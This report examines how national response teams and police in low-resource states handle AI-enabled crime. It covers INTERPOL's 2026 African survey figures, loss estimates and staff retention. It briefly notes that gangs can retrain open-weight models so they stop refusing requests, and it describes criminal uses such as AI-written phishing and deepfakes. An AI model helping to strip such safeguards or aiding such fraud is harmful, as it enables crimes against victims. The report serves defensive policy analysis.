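# Building incident response capacity in low-resource states for AI-enabled crime

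## Who responds to digital crime in a poor state

Incident response means detecting a digital attack or fraud, containing it, preserving evidence, restoring service and warning others. A large company in a rich country does much of this itself, with its own security staff and specialists on contract, but few victims in a low-resource state can do the same. A low-resource state is one whose police and response teams lack the money, staff or tools to handle serious digital crime without outside help. Most are low- or lower-middle-income countries.

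In a poor state, two public bodies handle most of the response to digital crime. The police cyber unit investigates the crime and looks for the perpetrators. The national response team receives reports of computer security incidents, analyses them and coordinates the response for the whole country. These teams are called CSIRTs, CERTs or CIRTs, and an outsider can infer very little from which name a team uses. *Getting started with a national CSIRT* (Duijnhoven, Poppink et al., 2021), a guide for governments funded by the Dutch government, states that CERT is the oldest name but belongs to Carnegie Mellon University, while anyone may use CSIRT without a licence.

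In AI-enabled crime, an AI model does part of the work, such as writing lures, faking a voice or running an intrusion. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, used a 2026 survey in Africa to try to gauge how common such crime has become. The rest of the crime has changed little. Stolen money still has to go into somebody's account, and malicious software still has to run on somebody's computer, so the same people respond to it as to any other digital crime.

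### One attack, from report to warning

Suppose a clerk at a provincial hospital opens an email that looks like a supplier's invoice. A language model wrote it in the local language, without mistakes. The attachment lets an intruder into the network. Four days later, the intruder sets off ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the owner has to pay for the key, and staff can no longer open any patient records.

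A hospital's only technician might report a digital crime to the police, the internet provider or, if the technician knows it exists, the national response team. People used Ghana's point of contact for reporting cybercrime more than 50,000 times, according to the World Bank (2025), which helped to fund it. Bhutan's national team, which the bank also supported, handled around 1,200 incidents between 2016 and 2023, or about three a week. These figures are a poor guide to which country has more crime, because Ghana's counts contacts and Bhutan's counts cases.

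Whether the team takes the hospital's case depends on its constituency, meaning the organisations and people its mandate covers. Duijnhoven and colleagues report that Tunisia's team considers the entire country its constituency, but in many countries the constituency is government bodies and the operators of critical infrastructure. A public hospital probably qualifies there, but a shopkeeper who has lost a month's takings to a phone scammer using a cloned voice often does not, and goes to the police instead.

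The team's first task is to work out what happened. It asks for the ransom note, a copy of the malicious software and the network logs, and tries to find out how the intruder got in and which other machines they reached. This produces indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of the attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can search for on their own systems.

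The hospital's own staff then do most of the containment, unplugging machines and resetting passwords while the response team advises. A national team normally issues alerts, coordinates and passes on information. It does hands-on repair only if its mandate allows, and then only for some of the organizations it serves. The telecom operator can cut traffic to the intruder's server. In a fraud case, the bank or mobile-money operator matters most because only it can freeze the account that received the money, and thieves tend to move the money on within hours.

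Police and prosecutors handle the evidence. An investigator copies the disks exactly, along with the memory of any computers still switched on, and records who handled each copy and when, so that a court can rely on it. The prosecutor works out what the case must prove and, in many legal systems, asks a judge to order the bank and the telecom operator to hand over customer records.

Much of the evidence the police need will be abroad, perhaps with an email provider in one country and a server-rental firm in another. The police can send a preservation request, which is an urgent request to keep data unaltered while they prepare a formal request for it. The formal request then goes through mutual legal assistance, the procedure for asking another state to obtain evidence for a criminal case. That can take many months, and companies delete old logs on a schedule, so the logs may already be gone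 if the police send the preservation request late.

Meanwhile, the hospital has to rebuild its computers and restore its records from backups, if it kept any. The response team can check that the intruder's way in is closed. Somebody has to pay for this work at short notice, but a ministry may take weeks to buy anything. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) includes contingency financing and pre-approved response mechanisms for such emergencies.

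Last, the response team warns other hospitals and national teams abroad by sending them the indicators with the hospital's name removed. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how this sharing goes wrong. Some teams answer a foreign colleague only once the attack has begun to spread in their own country, and others want something in return. Staff who have built up contacts abroad also change jobs and take the contacts with them. The brief draws on interviews and questionnaires with twelve national teams, none from a low-income country, so conditions in the poorest states could well be worse than it describes.

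Duijnhoven and colleagues estimate that this emergency work makes up about 20% of what a national team does. The rest is prevention, detection, information sharing and outreach. The figure is a rule of thumb, but it implies that a team of five has about one person's working time for emergencies.

### Restoring service against keeping evidence

The response team and the police often have different priorities. When an attacker encrypts a hospital's files, the response team wants to help the hospital get its wards working by evening. The quickest way is to wipe the computers and reinstall everything. This destroys the logs, the malicious software and the contents of memory, which occasionally include the key needed to unlock the files. The police would rather leave the machines untouched until an investigator has copied them, but one investigator with one forensic workstation may need days to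 copy a dozen disks.

The response team and a detective can disagree about the intruder's server too. The response team wants the operator to block it at once and every other hospital to have its address. The detective may prefer to leave the connection open for a while to watch who uses it, and may worry that a warning to two hundred organisations will also reach the suspect.

Firms talk to a response team partly because they expect confidentiality, whereas a police file can end up in open court. Dominioni and Hinkel found that organisations hold back information about incidents because they fear for their reputation, and that close ties between a national team and the defence sector can also reduce trust in the team. A team that seems to pass everything straight to the police risks losing trust in the same way, but if it passes on nothing, the police have no case.

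European agencies try to agree on the duties of incident responders and police before an attack. ENISA's *Aspects of Cooperation between CSIRTs and LE* (2022), training material from the EU's cybersecurity agency, contains a ransomware exercise and a matrix that divides duties between computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) and law enforcement (LE). A common compromise between preserving evidence and restoring service is to copy the disks of a few well-chosen machines first and release the rest for repair. This is harder with little money. A hospital may have no spare computers to work on while the police hold the originals, and the police may lack spare disks for the copies.

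### Who can see an AI model at work

The fake invoice came from a language model, and the kind of model matters to the investigation. People can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can log use and ban accounts. If the intruder used a closed model, the request passed through the developer's computers, and there may be a record linking it to an account, a payment and an internet address. Police can ask for that record, but the lead is unreliable because criminals can use stolen accounts and a request for a polite invoice looks like ordinary office work.

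Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, and change them or run the model on their own machines. If a gang runs the model on its own machines, the developer cannot see its requests and has no account to close. The gang can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. Some users instead run open-weight models through a hosting company, which may hold logs much as a closed model's developer would. Investigators therefore need to know both which model was used and whose machine it ran on.

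This changes little for the hospital's technician, since containment and recovery are the same whether a person or a model wrote the email. It makes more difference to the investigators. Because the gang ran the model on its own computer, no company could notice the misuse early, and the investigators have one fewer place to send a preservation request.

### The outside bodies

Cyber capacity building is outside help with the people, institutions, laws and tools a state uses to deal with digital threats. Seven organisations appear repeatedly in this work.

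- INTERPOL connects the police forces of its 196 member countries, carries requests and intelligence between them and coordinates joint operations; arrests remain the job of national police.
- The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and it helps governments to plan and set up national response teams.
- The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is the worldwide association of response teams, founded in 1990 after the Internet Worm of 1988 had shown that teams needed to coordinate.
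- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) is a platform where governments, companies and other organisations coordinate their capacity-building projects.
- AfricaCERT is the regional association of response teams in Africa.
- The Council of Europe, a body of 46 states separate from the European Union, oversees the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty open to countries outside Europe, and trains police, prosecutors and judges to use it.
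- The World Bank finances response teams, strategies and laws. It put $250 million of financing and $20 million of grants into 64 countries between 2013 and 2023, which averages a little over $4 million per country for the decade.

Helping less-prepared countries is partly self-interested. In the ITU's *Resolution 58* (2024), member states noted that an attack launched from those countries' networks could affect everyone else's interconnected networks.

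Much of the help is tooling transfer, which means giving a recipient state software, data feeds or equipment, along with what it needs to keep them working. Keeping them working is the more expensive part, because licences expire and hardware breaks after the donor's project has closed. Most of the rest is training. Its lasting value depends on training retention, which is the share of trained staff who are still on the team some years later and the share of what they learned that the team still uses. A course for twenty people is worth little to a team if eighteen of them have left for jobs at banks by the third year.

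### How many states have a national team

The ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) found national response teams in 139 countries, while 55 had no team and were not preparing one. It also breaks this count down by income group.

| Income group | Countries with a national response team, 2024 |
|---|---|
| High | 89% |
| Upper-middle | 70% |
| Lower-middle | 67% |
| Low | 46% |

The share of countries with a team is nearly the same in the two middle groups but drops steeply in the bottom group, where more than half have none. The index covers only whether a team exists, and the ITU warns that it does not measure quality.

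The annex to Dominioni and Hinkel's brief has a newer list, for August 2025, which names 145 states. It doesn't group them by income, but the share of states listed ranges from 96% in Europe to 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania. The list has six more states than the ITU's count, but this need not mean six new teams, because there is no agreed definition of a national team and Dominioni and Hinkel included some government teams that also serve as national ones. Chad, Mali, Niger and Haiti are missing from the list. Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan are on it, so a listed state may not have a working emergency service.

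The World Bank uses a far lower figure for Africa than Dominioni and Hinkel's 59%. *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024), the bank's guidance for developing countries, was produced jointly with FIRST and covers the spread of response teams across regions and income groups. The bank has since quoted FIRST's count of countries with at least one operational response team, which was 5 of 22 in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa, or 31% overall. The bank's two regions exclude North Africa, but this accounts for only a little of the gap.

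FIRST's figure is probably lower than the longer list mainly because its criteria are stricter. The World Bank does not explain how FIRST counted, but *Cyber Incident Management in Low-Income Countries*, by Hountomey, Bahsi and colleagues, notes that FIRST assesses membership applicants against set criteria and through a site visit, while AfricaCERT's conditions are looser. If FIRST counted only teams it had admitted, its figure would be expected to be low. The true number of African states with a team that could help the hospital is probably closer to FIRST's figure than to the longer list, though nobody has tested all the teams.

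The SIM3 model, a standard way to assess how well developed an incident response team is, scores the team from 0 to 4 on each of 44 points covering its organisation, people, tools and processes. Commonwealth countries scored themselves on it during a British and Singaporean project. The resulting guide, the *Commonwealth nCSIRT Capacity Building Programme* (2021), reports that the most common weaknesses were poor staff training and retention and a lack of formal, written processes. Because the countries scored themselves, the scores may be too high.

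New teams appear slowly. By the time of the Commonwealth guide, the ITU had assessed the readiness of 76 countries and helped establish or improve 14 teams. By March 2026, it had completed more than 85 assessments, established 24 teams and improved 6, according to its *Cybersecurity for Digital Development* (2026).

Some governments at the Commonwealth workshops could not realistically fund a national team with dedicated staff in the short term, so the organisers steered them towards public awareness campaigns. If the hospital is in such a country, a team responsible for the government's own networks may respond. If no such team can help, AfricaCERT can act as a response team of last resort for networks in the African internet registry's region, as Dominioni and Hinkel note.

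## How much crime involves AI: INTERPOL's 2026 survey in Africa

A national team with very little time for emergencies would want to know how often AI turns up in its cases, but nobody yet knows what share of Africa's cybercrime involves AI. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) gives the most quoted estimate, 55% of cases in 2025, but this is probably a misdescription of INTERPOL's own survey. The 55% appears to be the share of countries that see AI in crime at least occasionally.

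### Who answered

INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries in 2025, and 36 of them replied (73%). The response rate was 94% in West Africa and 85% in Southern Africa, but only 63% in Central Africa and 56% in East Africa. The answers came from police agencies, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities. INTERPOL does not name the 13 countries that didn't reply. If some of them lacked the staff to respond, the results make African policing look better staffed than it is.

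INTERPOL then compared the answers with data from private partners to "validate trends and eliminate reporting bias". The partners were the security companies Fortinet, TrendAI and S2W, the payments company Mastercard, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that looks for vulnerable machines on the internet. Some of the answers can be checked against their data. For example, Fortinet recorded 40.5 million botnet detections in Cameroon. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

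But detecting an infected computer in Cameroon doesn't show whether a language model wrote the email that infected it. None of the partner data that INTERPOL printed counts AI use, so the data can't confirm the 55%. A company's detections also depend on where its customers are, which may be one reason South Africa had 92% of TrendAI's ransomware detections in Africa.

### Twenty countries out of 36

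INTERPOL splits its 55% into 47% "occasionally" and 8% "frequently". These words make little sense for crimes, because a single fraud either involved AI or didn't. They make more sense as a country's answer to a question about how often its investigators see AI. INTERPOL's chart of the results has exactly that kind of scale: never, rarely, occasionally, frequently and not sure. With 36 countries replying, the arithmetic is:

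- 17 ÷ 36 = 47.2%, which rounds to 47%
- 3 ÷ 36 = 8.3%, which rounds to 8%
- 20 ÷ 36 = 55.6%, which rounds to 56%

The 55% figure probably comes from adding two rounded percentages, since no whole number of countries out of 36 gives 55%. Seventeen countries (47%) probably answered "occasionally" and three (8%) "frequently". These counts are inferred, because INTERPOL printed neither the question nor the number of countries that gave each answer.

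One matching percentage could easily be luck, because 36 replies can produce 37 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100, so one picked at random would match more than a third of the time. But INTERPOL's figures on police capacity are also consistent with 36 replies.

| What INTERPOL reports | Percentage | Countries out of 36 that would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with insufficient digital forensics tools | 94% | 34 |
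| Agencies short of budget, vehicles, phone-tracking devices and specialists | 78% | 28 |
| Countries with a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people | 17% | 6 |
| Forensic units with working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22% | 8 |
| Intelligence analysts with advanced AI expertise | 8% | 3 |
| Agencies whose main barrier to adopting AI tools is a lack of expertise | 92% | 33 |
| Respondents reporting slow data exchange between agencies | 72% | 26 |
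| Respondents naming cross-border cooperation as the biggest barrier to investigations | 89% | 32 |

Eight unrelated numbers would all fit by chance about once in 3,000 tries. The question on scam centres, which are workplaces where people commit online fraud in bulk, adds to the evidence. Its six answers convert to 3, 4, 6, 6, 12 and 5 countries, which add up to 36. For this question, INTERPOL does describe the results as shares of countries.

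Some of the survey's other percentages can't be shares of 36 countries. The breakdown of cybercrime by type gives 10% for business email compromise and 7% for ransomware and banking malware, but no whole number of countries out of 36 comes to either percentage. The chart must show something else, perhaps how many times countries ticked each crime on a list.

The same check changes the meaning of some capacity figures. INTERPOL writes that just 8% of intelligence analysts have advanced AI expertise. That claim would require a headcount of analysts and a common test of their skills, and INTERPOL describes neither. More likely, three countries rated their analysts as advanced, and those three might employ half the continent's analysts or hardly any of them. Similarly, the figure of 22% for forensic units probably represents eight countries.

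A count of 20 countries that see AI in crime at least occasionally is very weak evidence of how many crimes involve it. A country with 5,000 cases a year could fairly answer "occasionally" whether AI was involved in 50 of them (1%) or 1,000 (20%). INTERPOL also reports that most frontline officers have had no training in recognising AI-generated material, so a country may answer "rarely" because nobody looked. The true share could be far below 55% or above it.

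The claim became firmer as people repeated it. INTERPOL's (2026) press release said that AI "is enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes". OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, then published *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million*, and the OECD's international incident database included an AI-generated entry titled *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026). A year earlier, INTERPOL (2025) had been more careful with one of the previous survey's results, writing that two-thirds of the member countries surveyed put cybercrime at a medium-to-high share of all crime. The 2026 report calls the 55% a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure.

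### What the police lack

The capacity figures are more trustworthy, at least as counts of countries, because a police force knows how many people work in its cyber unit. Six countries apparently have more than 100 people in theirs, while INTERPOL reports that many units have fewer than ten. Whether tools are "insufficient" is a matter of opinion, and agencies that hope for donated equipment have some reason to report a shortage to INTERPOL, which runs training and support programmes. Still, 34 out of 36 countries said their tools were insufficient, so a few exaggerated answers wouldn't change the overall result.

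Slow data exchange probably does the most damage in fraud cases, where hours matter. INTERPOL reports that a bank often can't freeze an account without a court order, which can take weeks or months.

About a third of agencies reported using AI themselves for threat detection, and 31% for digital forensics and for searching public sources. Most still do this work by hand.

### Where the loss figures come from

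INTERPOL also reports that cybercrime cost Africa $484 million in 2025, up from $192 million a year earlier, and that it had 87,000 victims, up from 35,000. It attributes the rise mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated social engineering. It cites Microsoft for the loss figures, but Microsoft's press release *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) describes the same amounts as the total value of cybercrime and credits them to the World Economic Forum.

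The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) shows that the amounts INTERPOL printed as Africa's losses are the losses police linked to two INTERPOL-coordinated operations: $192,976,558 for Operation Serengeti in 2024 and $484,965,199 for Serengeti 2.0 in 2025. INTERPOL had supplied both totals, and two other organisations repeated them before INTERPOL printed them as losses for the whole continent.

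The totals can't be used to estimate a year of crime in Africa. The first operation lasted two months, and INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) describes its losses as worldwide. The second ran from June to August. According to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025), Zambian police uncovered an investment fraud with 65,000 victims and an estimated $300 million in losses. The operation's total probably includes this case, which would make up most of it. The other cases would then come to about $185 million and 23,000 victims, less than in 2024.

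INTERPOL's account of the Zambian fraud mentions advertising campaigns, cryptocurrency and several apps that victims had to download, but not AI. So the rise from $192 million to $484 million is poor evidence that AI is making crime more costly.

The African report also includes an estimate of at least $5 billion in direct damage in 2025, ten times the other figure. INTERPOL doesn't explain the difference beyond noting that many losses go unreported and that countries count them differently.

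### What criminals use AI for

The individual cases are better evidence than the totals that AI-enabled crime is a real problem. In Uganda, criminals circulated a deepfake (a video that AI has made or altered to show a real person) of the billionaire Sudhir Ruparelia promoting an investment scheme. INTERPOL reports that victims lost more than $2 million before the authorities stepped in. Its source is an article in CEO East Africa, a business publication, about a public warning from Ruparelia. The article is good evidence that the scam existed, but the loss figure would be more reliable if it came from a police file.

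INTERPOL also cites the identity-checking company Smile ID, which reported a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents across Africa between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. INTERPOL gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from ten incidents to seventy or from ten thousand to seventy thousand.

Some criminals use AI to create synthetic identities. They combine a real person's details with made-up ones, generate a matching face or document, and use the identity to open a bank account, take out a mobile loan or register a SIM card. A bank may then freeze the right account and still be unable to tell investigators who controls it.

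AI also helps criminals write deceptive messages. In phishing, these messages try to get the recipient to reveal a password or open a malicious file. In business email compromise, the criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, and a language model can copy the executive's tone and the company's jargon. Microsoft reports that 54% of people click on AI-enhanced phishing messages, 4.5 times the rate for traditional ones (about 12%). If this difference holds outside Microsoft's data, a small team should expect many more compromised accounts from the same number of emails.

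Sextortion is blackmail with intimate images, real or fake. Criminals can now make a convincing explicit image from a single ordinary photograph, according to the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, which INTERPOL cites. But INTERPOL's largest number on sextortion is TrendAI's 600,000 detections in 2025, and most of those were mass emails sent by a botnet called Phorpiex. The emails threatened to release intimate content unless the recipient paid in cryptocurrency, which the sender could do without having any image of the recipient. INTERPOL doesn't say how many of the messages included an AI-made image.

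### Asia and the claim of 4.5 times the profit

INTERPOL's Asia and South Pacific cyberthreat assessment dates from August 2024, before the year the African survey covers. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) is more recent and covers both regions. In Asia and the Pacific, criminals have cloned executives' voices for live phone calls to staff and used AI to build fake investment dashboards. The methods in Africa are much the same, and INTERPOL doesn't estimate what share of frauds in either region involves them.

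INTERPOL can count the fraud-related alerts that its members circulate through it. Between 2024 and 2025, these rose by 60% in Africa, 47% in Asia and the Pacific, and 54% worldwide. INTERPOL presents the worldwide rise as a sign both of how bad fraud has become and of better police cooperation. Either could be true, but it is impossible to tell which from the number of alerts alone.

The fraud assessment also describes a growing scam in West and Central Africa that needs little technology. Recruiters promise students and unemployed young people a job or a place to study abroad, charge them a fee, and then force them to recruit their relatives. They work through messaging apps, mobile money and personal contact, so a response team that prepared only for deepfakes would be of little use to the victims.

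The fraud assessment's most widely repeated claim is that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", as INTERPOL (2026) announced in a press release. In the assessment, this figure is an estimate with only one cited source, a post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It is unrelated to Microsoft's figure of 4.5, which is about clicks.

Chainalysis looked only at cryptocurrency scams. It compared the revenue of known scammers who had bought AI tools with blockchain payments with that of other scammers, according to Investment Executive. Operations linked to an AI vendor took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The ratio of about 4.5 may not hold for profit, which also depends on what each operation spent on staff,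 advertising and software.

The comparison can't show that AI caused the difference either. A large scam operation has more money to spend on tools, so it may buy AI because it is already successful. A gang that downloads a free open-weight model pays no vendor, so Chainalysis has no purchase to trace and would count the gang among the traditional scammers unless it had paid for some other AI tool.

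### What a response team would have to record

To find the true share, somebody has to record AI involvement case by case, including the cases without any. For each case, the team would need to write down:

- whether anyone looked for AI, and whether they confirmed it, suspected it, ruled it out or couldn't tell
- the evidence, such as a model on a seized laptop, a developer's records or a forensic examination of a recording
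- which part of the crime AI did, such as writing the lure, faking the voice or running the intrusion
- which model it was and whose machine it ran on, if known
- the date, the loss and a case number shared with the police and foreign teams, so that they don't count the same fraud twice

The first item matters most because an empty box on a form with only an "AI involved" option could mean either that an investigator ruled AI out or that nobody checked.

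A team of five can't examine thousands of cases, but it could examine 200 picked at random each year. If it could determine whether AI was used in every one, the resulting share would normally be within about seven percentage points of the true share for all its reported cases. Many cases would stay unsettled, though, because a well-written email may come from a language model or a skilled writer. Suppose the team confirms AI in 30 of the 200 cases, rules it out in 50 and can't tell in the other 120. The true share in the sample could then be anywhere between 15% and 75%.

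Examining seized phones and computers would narrow that range, since they may hold the model, the requests typed into it or a receipt from an AI service. But 34 of the 36 countries apparently lack the forensic tools to do this.

Even complete police records would cover only the crimes that people report. In INTERPOL's survey, 89% of respondents called underreporting a pervasive problem, and victims of sextortion often stay silent out of shame. If AI is more common in unreported crimes than in reported ones, police records will understate how often criminals use it, and researchers would have to survey the public to find out by how much.

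## Staff and training in sixteen national response teams

Checking even 200 cases a year for signs of AI takes trained people, and most national response teams in poorer countries don't have enough of them. The fullest account of the problem is an AfricaCERT-led study by Hountomey and colleagues. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise commissioned it for its 2021 research programme, and the Canadian government funded it. Only one of the sixteen teams in the results said it had enough resources to do its job.

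Twenty-eight people answered on behalf of national teams. The researchers dropped ten incomplete answers and merged three from Trinidad and Tobago into one, which left sixteen teams: ten in Africa, three in Asia, and three in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also held ten in-depth interviews with outside experts and staff from some of the teams.

### What the teams reported

| What the teams reported | Teams out of 16 |
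|---|---|
| Enough resources to fulfil their responsibilities | 1 |
| Shortages that affect the quality of their service | 11 |
| Major shortages that limit their ability to provide services | 4 |
| Less than $10,000 a year for developing staff skills | 10 |
| Less than $10,000 a year for equipment and tools | 4 |
| No reliable phone and email for receiving reports | 4 |
| No reliable internet connection | 2 |

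Most of the teams had less than $50,000 a year for equipment and tools. The four teams without reliable phone and email could miss a report from a hospital.

All but one team blamed its staffing problems on having too few people or people without the right qualifications. Teams struggled to hire because they lacked money or because their country had too few experts. Training existing staff was also hard because budgets were small, good trainers were scarce and people were too busy. Price can't be the whole explanation, since edX and Coursera offer free or cheap courses online, yet twelve teams had never used edX and nine had never used Coursera. A team of five that sends two people to a week of training has only three left to handle every incident.

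Fourteen teams rated their own incident coordination as intermediate or advanced, and ten gave their forensic work the same rating. These ratings are hard to reconcile with shortages at fifteen of the sixteen teams. Some teams probably overrated themselves, although a team can also do good work on the few cases it has time for.

The published results on future plans contain only two answers, "new service" and "expand", so a team that planned neither may have had no option to select. This may explain why all sixteen teams apparently intended to add or expand every one of 21 services within five years.

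### Which countries are missing

The study's title refers to low-income countries, but the study lists only five of the sixteen (Bangladesh, Benin, Malawi, Togo and Zambia) as least developed countries. Trinidad and Tobago, Mauritius and Uruguay each had a GDP per head above $20,000, compared with $1,060 in Malawi. The sixteen are therefore a poor guide to the poorest states, although a team in a fairly prosperous country can also be short of money and staff.

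Countries without a national team couldn't take part. The ten people who didn't finish the questionnaire may have been too busy, in which case the results make teams look better off than they are. The sixteen teams also seem well connected, since fifteen had used training from FIRST and thirteen from the ITU.

Later work covers the number of teams more than their staff. Participants in a roundtable held by the Africa Center (2024), a US government institution that studies African security, put the number of national teams in Africa at about 37, almost twice as many as five years earlier. If they were right, many of these teams are new and compete for the same few specialists.

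In 2025, the ITU assessed the readiness or maturity of national teams in eleven countries, including Mali, The Gambia, Honduras and Tajikistan. These assessments cover some of the places the survey missed. Zambia is the only country on both lists, so its assessment could be used to check what its team said about itself in the survey.

Bangladesh's team is another of the sixteen. The World Bank, which helped to set it up, has since said that the team resolves 70% of reported incidents within two hours. This figure is more informative than a self-rating, but it depends heavily on what counts as an incident. For example, getting a hosting company to remove a fake website takes much less work than restoring a hospital's encrypted files.

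### Why trained people leave

Burnout and low salary are the two main reasons response staff leave, according to ITU's *CSIRT Staffing* (2016), a set of training slides. Each can make the other worse. When one analyst leaves a team of five, the other four have to take on that analyst's work and night calls for the same pay.

Civil services usually set pay by grade and length of service, so a response team can't simply match an offer from a bank. A 26-year-old who can analyse malicious software may earn the same as any other junior official. The World Bank reports that governments worry about losing security staff to better-paid jobs in private companies or abroad.

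Private demand for cybersecurity staff has grown quickly in some of these countries. LinkedIn data from 2022, which the World Bank cites, showed that advertised cybersecurity jobs rose 55% in Indonesia and 76% in Brazil, compared with an average of 35%. Indonesia's national team was one of the sixteen in the survey.

Emigration can hurt a small country even more, because it may have only a handful of specialists. Andrew Toimoana, who directed Tonga's digital transformation department, told an ITU discussion that Tonga and most of its Pacific neighbours would struggle to keep their experts on the islands. The Philippines has a much larger workforce but a similar problem. The Star's *Tech brain drain fuels Philippines' cybersecurity skills gap* (2024) describes security experts as the latest professionals to leave, after nurses, engineers and doctors.

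Police cyber units can lose trained staff to rotation as well as resignation. Many forces move officers between posts every few years, to limit corruption or prepare them for promotion. An officer who has learned to extract data from a seized phone may then spend the next three years on traffic duty.

It is much less clear how many people leave. Hountomey and colleagues list keeping qualified staff among the teams' main challenges, and Dominioni and Hinkel describe how high turnover damages trust between national teams, but neither gives a turnover rate. A team could calculate its own by keeping a spreadsheet of everyone it has trained and checking once a year who still does the work.

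### Ten trained people, three years later

No measured attrition rate is available, so this example uses two invented rates to show how much the rate matters. Suppose a donor trains ten people in one team, and the team then loses either 25% or 10% of those remaining each year.

| Years after the course | Still there at 25% annual loss | Still there at 10% annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
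| 3 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

A team of ten that loses 25% of its staff each year would have 4.2 of its original members left after three years (10 × 0.75³), while one that loses 10% would have 7.3 (10 × 0.9³). Hountomey and colleagues note that the EU agency ENISA expects a team to need five years to reach the advanced stage of its maturity model. At 25% annual loss, about three-quarters of the original staff would have left by then.

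The example is too simple in at least two ways. People who stay forget skills they don't use, so a team can lose skills faster than it loses staff. Trained people may also leave at a different rate from everyone else. Bills, Manley and Lord, in *Enabling the Sustainability and Success*, a 2021 guide from Carnegie Mellon University, argue that professional development helps a team keep its staff. But a course that ends in a well-known certificate could make staff more likely to leave, because it makes it easier to get a job at a bank.

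Small teams also risk losing everyone they train, which averages don't show. If a team sends two people on a course and each has a 42% chance of staying three years, there is about a one-in-three chance that both will have left by then (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34). With 10% annual loss, the chance is only 7%.

Staff turnover is a serious problem for one-off courses. Morocco's information security directorate is due to train representatives of response teams from more than 20 African countries from 7 to 10 December 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Cybersécurité : le Maroc accueille une formation* (2026). If a country sends one person and its team loses a quarter of its staff every year, that person will more likely than not have left by the end of 2029.

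A four-day course can still teach people to use a new tool or recognise a new kind of attack, which they may need to do next month. It also introduces them to colleagues abroad. Bills and colleagues found that people who train together later call on one another during incidents, although they can lose contact when one of them leaves.

A team has to keep paying for training in the skills it always needs. To keep ten trained people, it has to train 2.5 replacements a year if it loses 25% of them annually, or one a year if it loses 10%. A training budget of $10,000 a year would allow $4,000 per replacement at the higher rate and $10,000 at the lower, with nothing left for refresher courses. Ten of the sixteen teams had budgets below $10,000. A donor whose budget ends after two or three years can pay to train the first ten people, but not their replacements.

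### Bonds and better pay

Governments can try to keep staff longer with a service bond, which requires them to stay for a fixed period after a course or repay its cost. Bonds cost the government little and could keep staff for the first year or two after an expensive course. But a bank that badly wants an analyst can pay off the bond, and good candidates may refuse to sign one. Published results from national response teams are hard to find, so it is unclear whether bonds keep people or just delay their departure.

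Better pay deals with the cause more directly. A government can create a separate pay scale for its response team or move the team out of the civil service. Togo chose the second approach, according to Hountomey and colleagues. The company Cyber Defense Africa runs the national team for the country's cybersecurity agency. The team earns its own income from training, membership dues and services for operators of critical infrastructure, and can offer staff incentives to stay.

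Hountomey and colleagues report that the Togolese team covers all its costs, an achievement in one of the poorest countries in the survey. But the team only opened in 2021, and the study doesn't include the number of staff who have left. A team that depends on fees may also put paying clients first, and these may not include a public hospital or a shopkeeper who has lost money to a scammer.

Ghana shows that a government can build a large staff with outside money. The World Bank says its support helped turn a team of three civil servants into a cybersecurity authority with more than 100 qualified staff. The authority does much more than respond to incidents, so its headcount doesn't show how many responders a country needs. It also doesn't show whether staff stay or the authority must constantly replace them.

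A team can sometimes pay for staff by spending less on tools. Bills and colleagues describe national teams that could have bought commercial software but hired skilled people instead, because skilled staff could get more out of free tools. Other teams warned that maintaining free tools can take up much of the working day. Moving money this way is only possible for a team with a large enough tools budget, and four of the sixteen had less than $10,000.

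### Written procedures

A written procedure limits what a team loses when staff leave. For a ransomware report, it might cover which logs to request first, how to store the malicious file safely, whom to phone at the telecom operator and when to involve the police. Without it, a new analyst may have to ask a former team member who now works for a bank.

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from national teams that, according to Bills and colleagues, lost many of their staff, including senior people, during revolutions or constitutional changes. Some nearly closed. The remaining staff moved into the vacant posts and followed written procedures to keep the most important work going while the teams trained new people and slowly rebuilt.

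Bills and colleagues don't name the teams or compare them with similar teams that had no written procedures, so this is testimony from experienced advisers, not a measured effect. It is still persuasive because it describes what happened after a loss much worse than 25% a year. Writing the procedures takes little besides staff time, so even the poorest of the sixteen teams could write them.

Procedures preserve routine work better than they preserve judgement. Someone can follow a checklist to block a server, but learning to take apart unfamiliar malware usually requires practice beside someone who already knows how. Bills and colleagues therefore recommend pairing junior and senior staff. They also recommend teaching everyone a set of basic tasks so that anyone can fill in during a crisis, keeping foreign contacts in a shared list, and introducing a second colleague to each contact.

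### Training replacements at home

Training of trainers means teaching a few people to give a course, so that the team no longer has to pay to send every recruit abroad. Hountomey and colleagues report that Egypt's national team sent experts to train its counterparts in Tanzania and Uganda, and that some teams hire international experts to prepare local trainers. The study doesn't track how many trainers went on to teach or how well their students did.

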